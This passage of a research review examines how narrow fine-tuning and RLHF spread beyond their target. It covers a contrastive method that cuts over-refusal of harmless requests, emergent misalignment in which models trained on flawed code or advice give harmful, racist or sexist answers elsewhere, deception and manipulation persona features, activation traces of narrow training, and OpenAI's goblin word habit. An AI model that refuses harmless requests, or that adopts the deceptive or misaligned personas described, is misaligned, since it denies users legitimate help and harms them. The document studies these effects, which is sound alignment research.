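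Their remedy adds a training stage before the usual safety training. This stage uses 250 harmless requests that sound harmful and 500 harmful requests. A contrastive loss pushes the hidden vectors of the two groups apart at a middle layer, while the later layers stay frozen. In the table, OR-Bench and PHTest are collections of harmless requests that sound harmful, and quality is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o-mini preferred the model's answer to the standard version's.

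| Model | Training | OR-Bench answered | PHTest answered | Safe responses to harmful requests | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Standard | 72% | 75% | 72% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Look-alikes added to the data | 69% | 75% | 77% | 50.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Contrastive stage first | 83% | 86% | 81% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 34% | 80% | 95% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Look-alikes added to the data | 53% | 83% | 95% | 49.9% |
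| Qwen2.5-7B | Contrastive stage first | 71% | 91% | 94% | 45.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | Standard | 59% | 85% | 93% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | Look-alikes added to the data | 59% | 85% | 91% | 49.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | Contrastive stage first | 85% | 90% | 91% | 46.0% |

The contrastive stage separates the two kinds of request much better than adding the look-alikes to the training data does, with little or no loss of safety. Even so, Qwen2.5-7B still refused 29% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench. The models did even better on a third collection, XSTest, but the contrastive stage had used its prompts. The researchers detected refusals by searching for typical words, so they would have counted an evasive answer without those words as a success.

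The extra stage also lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 45% to 39% on one set of science questions and from 56% to 51% on another. It slightly reduced the quality of answers in both larger models.

The best evidence that the method makes training more local comes from a test of Qwen2.5-1.5B on 300 ordinary instructions. Standard training sharply raised the probability that the model would refuse them, but with the contrastive stage that probability stayed flat. A developer trying to suppress insults could use the same approach, with quarrels as one group and history essays about William the Bastard as the other.

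### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change answers that have no visible connection to the training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with hidden security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers, including racist and sexist remarks, to some everyday questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-7B. They trained models on four datasets of subtly bad answers about code, law, medicine and security, and tested each model on general questions and on its own subject. They also tried several defences. One was a KL penalty that kept the model close to the original on the bad examples. Another mixed in 5% ordinary question-and-answer pairs, chosen because misaligned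 models predicted them much worse than the original did.

| Training subject | General questions: no defence | KL penalty | Selected data | Own subject: no defence | KL penalty | Selected data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 51.6% | 25.7% | 52.8% |
| Law | 25.3% | 2.2% | 0.8% | 22.7% | 8.7% | 21.7% |
| Medicine | 19.8% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 51.7% | 35.8% | 52.4% |
| Security | 26.3% | 2.0% | 1.3% | 16.8% | 6.6% | 18.2% |

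The percentages are shares of answers that GPT-4o-mini judged harmful but coherent. Before training, the share on general questions was 0.08%. The effect on general questions was therefore large, although most answers to them still weren't harmful. The figures for law and security on their own subjects look low partly because the judge rejected many of those answers as incoherent. Each figure comes from a single training run.

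As a control in the same study, Kaczér and colleagues also trained the model on good answers to the same kinds of question. The share of incoherent answers to general questions rose from 1% to about 11% after training on good code, 10% after good security advice and 6% after good legal advice, but did not rise after good medical advice. So even harmless training on a single subject can affect unrelated answers.

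### Why the broad solution comes more easily

A model could in principle learn to give bad legal advice without becoming misaligned on other subjects. To explain why misalignment spreads, Kaczér and colleagues summarise work by Soligo and colleagues (2026), who found that general misalignment takes a smaller change to the weights than misalignment on one subject, and is more stable. A KL penalty could suppress general misalignment, but a little further training without the penalty brought it back.

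In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to try to make a model learn a narrow task without changing its behaviour elsewhere. None of the schedules they tried gave clearly better behaviour on general questions at a similar training loss. They also found that training shifted the model's activations in similar directions on the training and test prompts. The model's activations on a test prompt before the narrow training could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. This is consistent with the shared-weights explanation.

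The shared direction may represent a type of character. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) compared four models before and after such training. The training strengthened internal features linked to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features linked to safety and to the role of an assistant. Strengthening a single feature in a well-behaved model could make up to 62% of its answers misaligned, and adjusting features in a misaligned model brought it almost back to normal.

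The form of the training data also mattered. Web documents about villains and domination strongly activated the same features, but fine-tuning on them did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, whereas fine-tuning on questions and answers based on the same content did.

In experiments with synthetic data, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment spread further between subjects on tasks the model had already learned well. This result is tentative because it comes from only six tasks. If it holds for language in general, suppressing words is more likely to have side effects, because language models are already very good at choosing between polite and rude words.

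### Penalising change in the right place

In Kaczér and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty cut misalignment on general questions by at least 90%, but it also cut the behaviour that training was meant to teach by 31–62%. That second effect is to be expected, because they measured the penalty on the training examples, where the wanted change takes place. In a task with redefined arithmetic symbols, the model reached about 30% accuracy without the penalty and 0% with it. The penalty did not cause this harm when the model learned to answer questions in Faroese, so the harm depends on how much the new behaviour differs from the old.

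A developer can instead compute the KL penalty on other data, where any change is unwanted. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven ways of preventing unwanted generalisation using a limited number of examples of good behaviour. Adding these examples to the training data was not enough. A simple KL penalty on them did better than more sophisticated methods, but every gain in alignment reduced how well the model learned what it was meant to learn.

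Their conclusion about mixing in data seems to conflict with Kaczér and colleagues' success with selected examples. The difference may come from the selection, since randomly chosen examples also did worse in Kaczér and colleagues' study and made more of the answers incoherent. With either approach, the developer has to know which behaviour to protect.

### Traces on unrelated text

A model can pass every behavioural test and still have changed internally in contexts far from its training. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues examined 33 narrowly trained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and others had learned to give bad advice, to express a love of cats, or to play a game in which the model gives hints about a secret word.

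The researchers ran 10,000 random web texts through each trained model and its original version, and averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens. They translated this difference into the tokens it most resembled. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training, even though the web texts were not. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the top tokens included "Culinary". Adding the difference back to the activations while the model generated text made the output closely resemble its training data, whatever the prompt.

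An AI agent with access to these results identified the general aim of the training for 91% of the models after at most five exchanges with them. Without the results, an agent did so for 39% of the models with up to 50 exchanges. Asking a model questions is therefore a poor way, on its own, to discover what narrow training has done to it.

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the traces affected predictions. They replaced the part of the activations that lay along the difference with its original value. This made predictions on the training data worse in all three models. It improved predictions on random web text in two of them, which means the training had slightly harmed those models' handling of unrelated text. In the third, the effect was no larger than that of a random change.

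The researchers suspect that overfitting causes these traces. If every training example has the same subject, the network can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time, without learning when it is relevant. Results from mixing in ordinary web text support this explanation. Adding one ordinary document for every ten training documents reduced the traces substantially, and with equal numbers the agent could no longer reliably identify the training. However, the mixing also made models learn the false facts less well, especially a small Llama model. Chat training on many subjects left few traces or none.

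A dataset of insults and polite alternatives also has a single subject, so training on it could produce a constant shift towards politeness in all of the model's output, even recipes. Ordinary RLHF with a toxicity penalty on varied prompts should be less likely to cause this.

### From teaching a behaviour to suppressing a word

Most of these experiments teach a model to do something, so the size of their effects may not carry over to suppression. Harmful answers to general questions had room to rise from 0.08% to 26%, but insults in recipes are already so rare that they can hardly fall. Any serious damage would have to come from what replaces them. If a developer trains the model to refuse instead of insulting someone, the refusal is a new behaviour that can spread to harmless requests. A loss that only lowers the probability of the insult carries less of this risk, provided that the freed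 probability goes to sensible words.

The bad answers in Kaczér and colleagues' datasets came from other models, whereas RLHF trains a model on its own samples, which usually causes less drift. This only partly protects against emergent misalignment, which researchers have also observed after reinforcement learning.

The preference for broad solutions is more likely to carry over, since it comes from how a network shares its weights and representations. "Write like a polite person" may be easier to learn than "avoid these 50 words when they are insults". If so, the update would also change jokes, villains' dialogue and blunt criticism. No experiment here tests this directly, but there is evidence that the effects of training against a behaviour can also spread. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, found that training models to stop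 refusing requests in just one domain also weakened their refusals in others, and that adding examples from the affected domains only partly repaired this.

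## Word habits in released models

AI companies rarely publish how the use of single words changes while they train a commercial model. OpenAI did so in April 2026, after ChatGPT had begun to put goblins and gremlins into metaphors where users didn't expect them. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the habit to a reward applied in one narrow setting. The reward made the words more likely, not less, but the case still tests whether a change made in one context affects word use in others.

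### How "goblin" spread through ChatGPT

OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" asked for the word to be included in a check of verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. A rare word can still be rare after a 175% rise, and OpenAI didn't find the increase especially alarming at the time.

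The rise was bigger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where the words were concentrated. One of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, "Nerdy", had a system prompt that included an instruction to use playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average response without that personality. The prompt probably explains part of this gap, since a model told to be playful will use more whimsical metaphors whatever its training.

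To look for a cause in the training, OpenAI compared responses to the same task with and without the two words. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, the reward for the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to the responses with those words. That figure doesn't show how much higher the scores were. It also doesn't show that the words themselves raised the scores, because a response that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too.

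In the most informative test of locality, OpenAI tracked the words during training with and without the Nerdy prompt. The Nerdy reward applied only when the prompt was present, but mentions rose by nearly the same relative proportion in both conditions. For example, if the rate tripled from 100 to 300 per 10,000 responses with the prompt, a rate of 2 without it would have risen to about 6.

The second increase is tiny in absolute terms. But if training had added the same amount to a rare word's logit in every context, we would expect the word's probability to rise by about the same proportion in each. By that standard, the update was hardly specific to any context. This fits the shared-weights explanation, but OpenAI reports no comparison run without the Nerdy reward, and other rewards in the same training could also have favoured creatures.

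### Reused outputs as a second route

A word can also spread because developers reuse a model's outputs as training data. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward favours a playful style, some of the rewarded responses mention goblins, and the model then mentions them more often. Some of its responses are then used for supervised fine-tuning, which strengthens the habit.

This loop could spread mentions of goblins to ordinary conversation even if reinforcement learning had changed only Nerdy responses. If a developer then used some of those responses as training examples without the Nerdy prompt, the next model would learn from imitating those examples to mention goblins in ordinary replies.

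OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, so goblins in the model's everyday answers are poor evidence about how far a reinforcement learning update spreads. The comparison with and without the Nerdy prompt is better evidence, because the reward was active in only one of the two conditions. OpenAI does not estimate how much the fine-tuning data and the spread of the update each contributed. The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were also tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

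### Attempts to remove the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. The drop required no change to the model's weights. If two thirds of the mentions came from that personality, moving its users to the default would remove most of that share. OpenAI also removed the reward from its training and filtered out training examples that contained creature words.

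These fixes came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had started before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 was released without the Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s ‘goblin’ problem* quotes a user who ran GPT-5.5 through OpenClaw, a tool for delegating tasks to AI agents, and found that it kept calling software bugs "gremlins" and "goblins".

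As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt for Codex, its coding tool. The instruction, reproduced in Willison (2026) and The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, forbids the model to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons "or other animals or creatures" unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. The ban is much wider than the habit because it covers every animal. A model that obeyed it could still help someone write software for tracking pigeons, but it could not use an apt comparison with a beehive.

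OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the ban, for users who want it to mention the creatures again. The command would have little purpose if the habit were no longer in the weights.

There is independent evidence for the habit and the ban. Users reported the goblins, and Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* found the instruction in a document that OpenAI had posted on GitHub. But outsiders can't check OpenAI's explanation, because it depends on the company's analysis of its own traffic, rewards and training data.

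The figures in OpenAI's account end with GPT-5.5, so they can't show whether removing the reward and filtering the data worked in a model trained after both changes, or whether the filter made later models worse at writing about real pigeons. Users have complained about other words in later versions of ChatGPT. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately*, from August 2026, reports an impression among users that it swears more often. This impression is weak evidence that the model changed, and weaker evidence that training caused the change.

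### "Delve", "nuanced" and human preferences

Other words may have spread because human raters slightly preferred the responses that contained them. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words, including "delve", that ChatGPT-3.5 used more than human authors did and that had become much more common in biomedical abstracts between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason. They found no sign that the words were unusually common in likely training data or in any regional variety of English.

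A comparison of two Llama 2 models suggested that the cause lay in later training. Juzek and Ward measured each model's average uncertainty per word on human abstracts and on ChatGPT's versions of them. The base model's uncertainty was almost the same on both, 1.616 on the human abstracts and 1.633 on ChatGPT's versions. The chat model's was lower on ChatGPT's versions, 0.886 compared with 1.051. The chat model therefore predicted ChatGPT's style more easily, but the test can't show how much of the difference came from the 21 words rather than other features of that style.

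In a follow-up study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.2-3B continue 9,853 abstracts from the halfway point. They found 814 words that the Instruct model used significantly more than the base model. All but one were also more common in the Instruct model's continuations than in the real second halves, so the later training had moved the model's vocabulary away from human usage.

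"Underscore" rose from 4.3 occurrences per million words in the base model's output to 124.9 in the Instruct model's, and "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4. The base model used "nuanced" only about once in its whole output, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but the Instruct model used it more than a hundred times. Some increases were due to subject matter. "Radar" made the list because a few of the abstracts were about radar and only the Instruct model stayed on topic.

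Juzek and Ward then asked whether people prefer text with these words. They made 30 pairs of abstracts with similar content and length. In each pair, one abstract had many of the overused words and the other had few. They recruited 400 participants from the Global South, where AI companies often hire raters, and kept 4,039 ratings after excluding careless ones. Participants chose the version with more of the words 52.4% of the time.

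Such a slight preference could produce such large increases only if the penalty for drift is weak or something else adds to the effect. A reward model usually scores responses so that the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one to the other. Here that is ln(52.4/47.6), or about 0.096. With a drift penalty of β = 0.1, the ideal update would multiply the odds of the favoured version by only 2.6. With a much weaker penalty of β = 0.02, it would multiply them by about 120.

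The results for "nuanced" don't fit well either. In pairs where the word-heavy version contained it, participants chose that version only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs, perhaps because they had learned to associate the word with AI. Meta also trained the Instruct model to follow instructions, use tools and avoid unsafe answers, so preference training isn't its only difference from the base model. Juzek and Ward think preference training is the likeliest cause, and their experiment makes this more plausible but doesn't prove it.

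Later training may also make some tokens rarer. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) found 0.49 em dashes per thousand words in text from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and none in text from the Instruct version. OpenAI's models reached 14.03. A drop in em dashes would be a closer match to suppression than the rise of "goblin" is. But the base model wrote only about 8,000 words, so the drop is from roughly four em dashes to zero.

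### A study that clears RLHF of blame

In *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, Mahapatra (2026) disputes that preference training causes these habits. The study covers 17 models, including four small ones that Mahapatra trained for a separate experiment. The other 13 each wrote 1,000 responses to essay prompts on 15 topics, and software counted 24 features, such as section headers, em dashes and the phrase "delve into". Mahapatra divided each feature's frequency by its frequency in a large sample of human text.

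On average, 83% of the features were more than 10% above or below the human rate. Base models also deviated. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B overused "delve into" the most, at 178 times the human rate. The table shows the average ratio across features for the four models that Mahapatra tested before and after instruction tuning.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
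| OLMo-1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | +1,194% | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | +174% | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | −14% | 0.89 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | +138% | 0.46 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the training had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. None of these p-values is below 0.05, so Mahapatra concludes that alignment training doesn't make the problem worse.

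The numbers don't support such a firm conclusion. Three of the four averages more than doubled, and a test on 24 features that vary this much could easily miss a large effect. Headers contribute roughly 90 of OLMo's average of 104.60. The ratio for headers is about 2,097, largely because they almost never appear in Dolma, OLMo's baseline text collection. Against the Pile, the baseline for most of the other models, the ratio would be about 2.6. Mahapatra also describes only the two Llama models as having had RLHF, and their averages moved in opposite directions.

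Llama-3.2-3B appears in both Mahapatra's study and Juzek and Ward's, with seemingly opposite results. Juzek and Ward tested words one at a time, on more than two million words from each version, and found hundreds of significant increases. Mahapatra tested whether an average over very different features had changed. That average nearly tripled, but the change wasn't statistically significant. Two models can also have the same average while overusing different words, so an unchanged average wouldn't show that the output stayed the same.

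Mahapatra's explanation for the habits is still useful. People ask chatbots for essays and explanations, which naturally contain more headers and conclusions than the mixed text in a training corpus. Comparing chatbot output with general human text therefore exaggerates the effect of later training. A comparison with the base model on the same prompts avoids this problem. Mahapatra also suggests that some features sustain themselves, because a response with one header is likely to continue in the same format. This would be the kind of cascade that matters for suppression, but Mahapatra hasn't tested the mechanism directly.

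### From a rewarded word to a penalised one

The goblin case is relevant to suppression because penalising a word instead of rewarding it reverses the sign of every logit change in a training step. If a small step that rewards "goblin" under the Nerdy prompt raises the word's probability elsewhere by a similar proportion, a small step that penalises it under that prompt should lower its probability elsewhere similarly. For an insult, this effect on other prompts would matter mainly where the word has a proper use, as in "William the Bastard".

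Over many steps, the effects of reward and penalty stop being symmetric. A rewarded word appears in more samples and so is rewarded more often, while a penalised word appears in fewer and so is penalised less often. Take the single-token case with a step size of 1, and assume that the rest of the probability is spread over many other tokens. A word that starts at 1 in 1,000 and receives a reward of 1 becomes about ten times as common after 900 average steps. With a reward of −1, its probability only falls by roughly half over the same number of steps. Reusing the model's outputs as training data would widen the difference. The spread of "goblin" is therefore a poor guide to how large the effects of suppressing a word would be.

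OpenAI also counted only the creature words. It didn't report which words they displaced, or whether the other words that could follow the same text kept their relative odds, so the case is no evidence about locality within a prediction. OpenAI says it had rewarded metaphors with creatures in general, so "raccoon" and "pigeon" may have been rewarded directly, as "goblin" was, rather than becoming more common because they are related to it.
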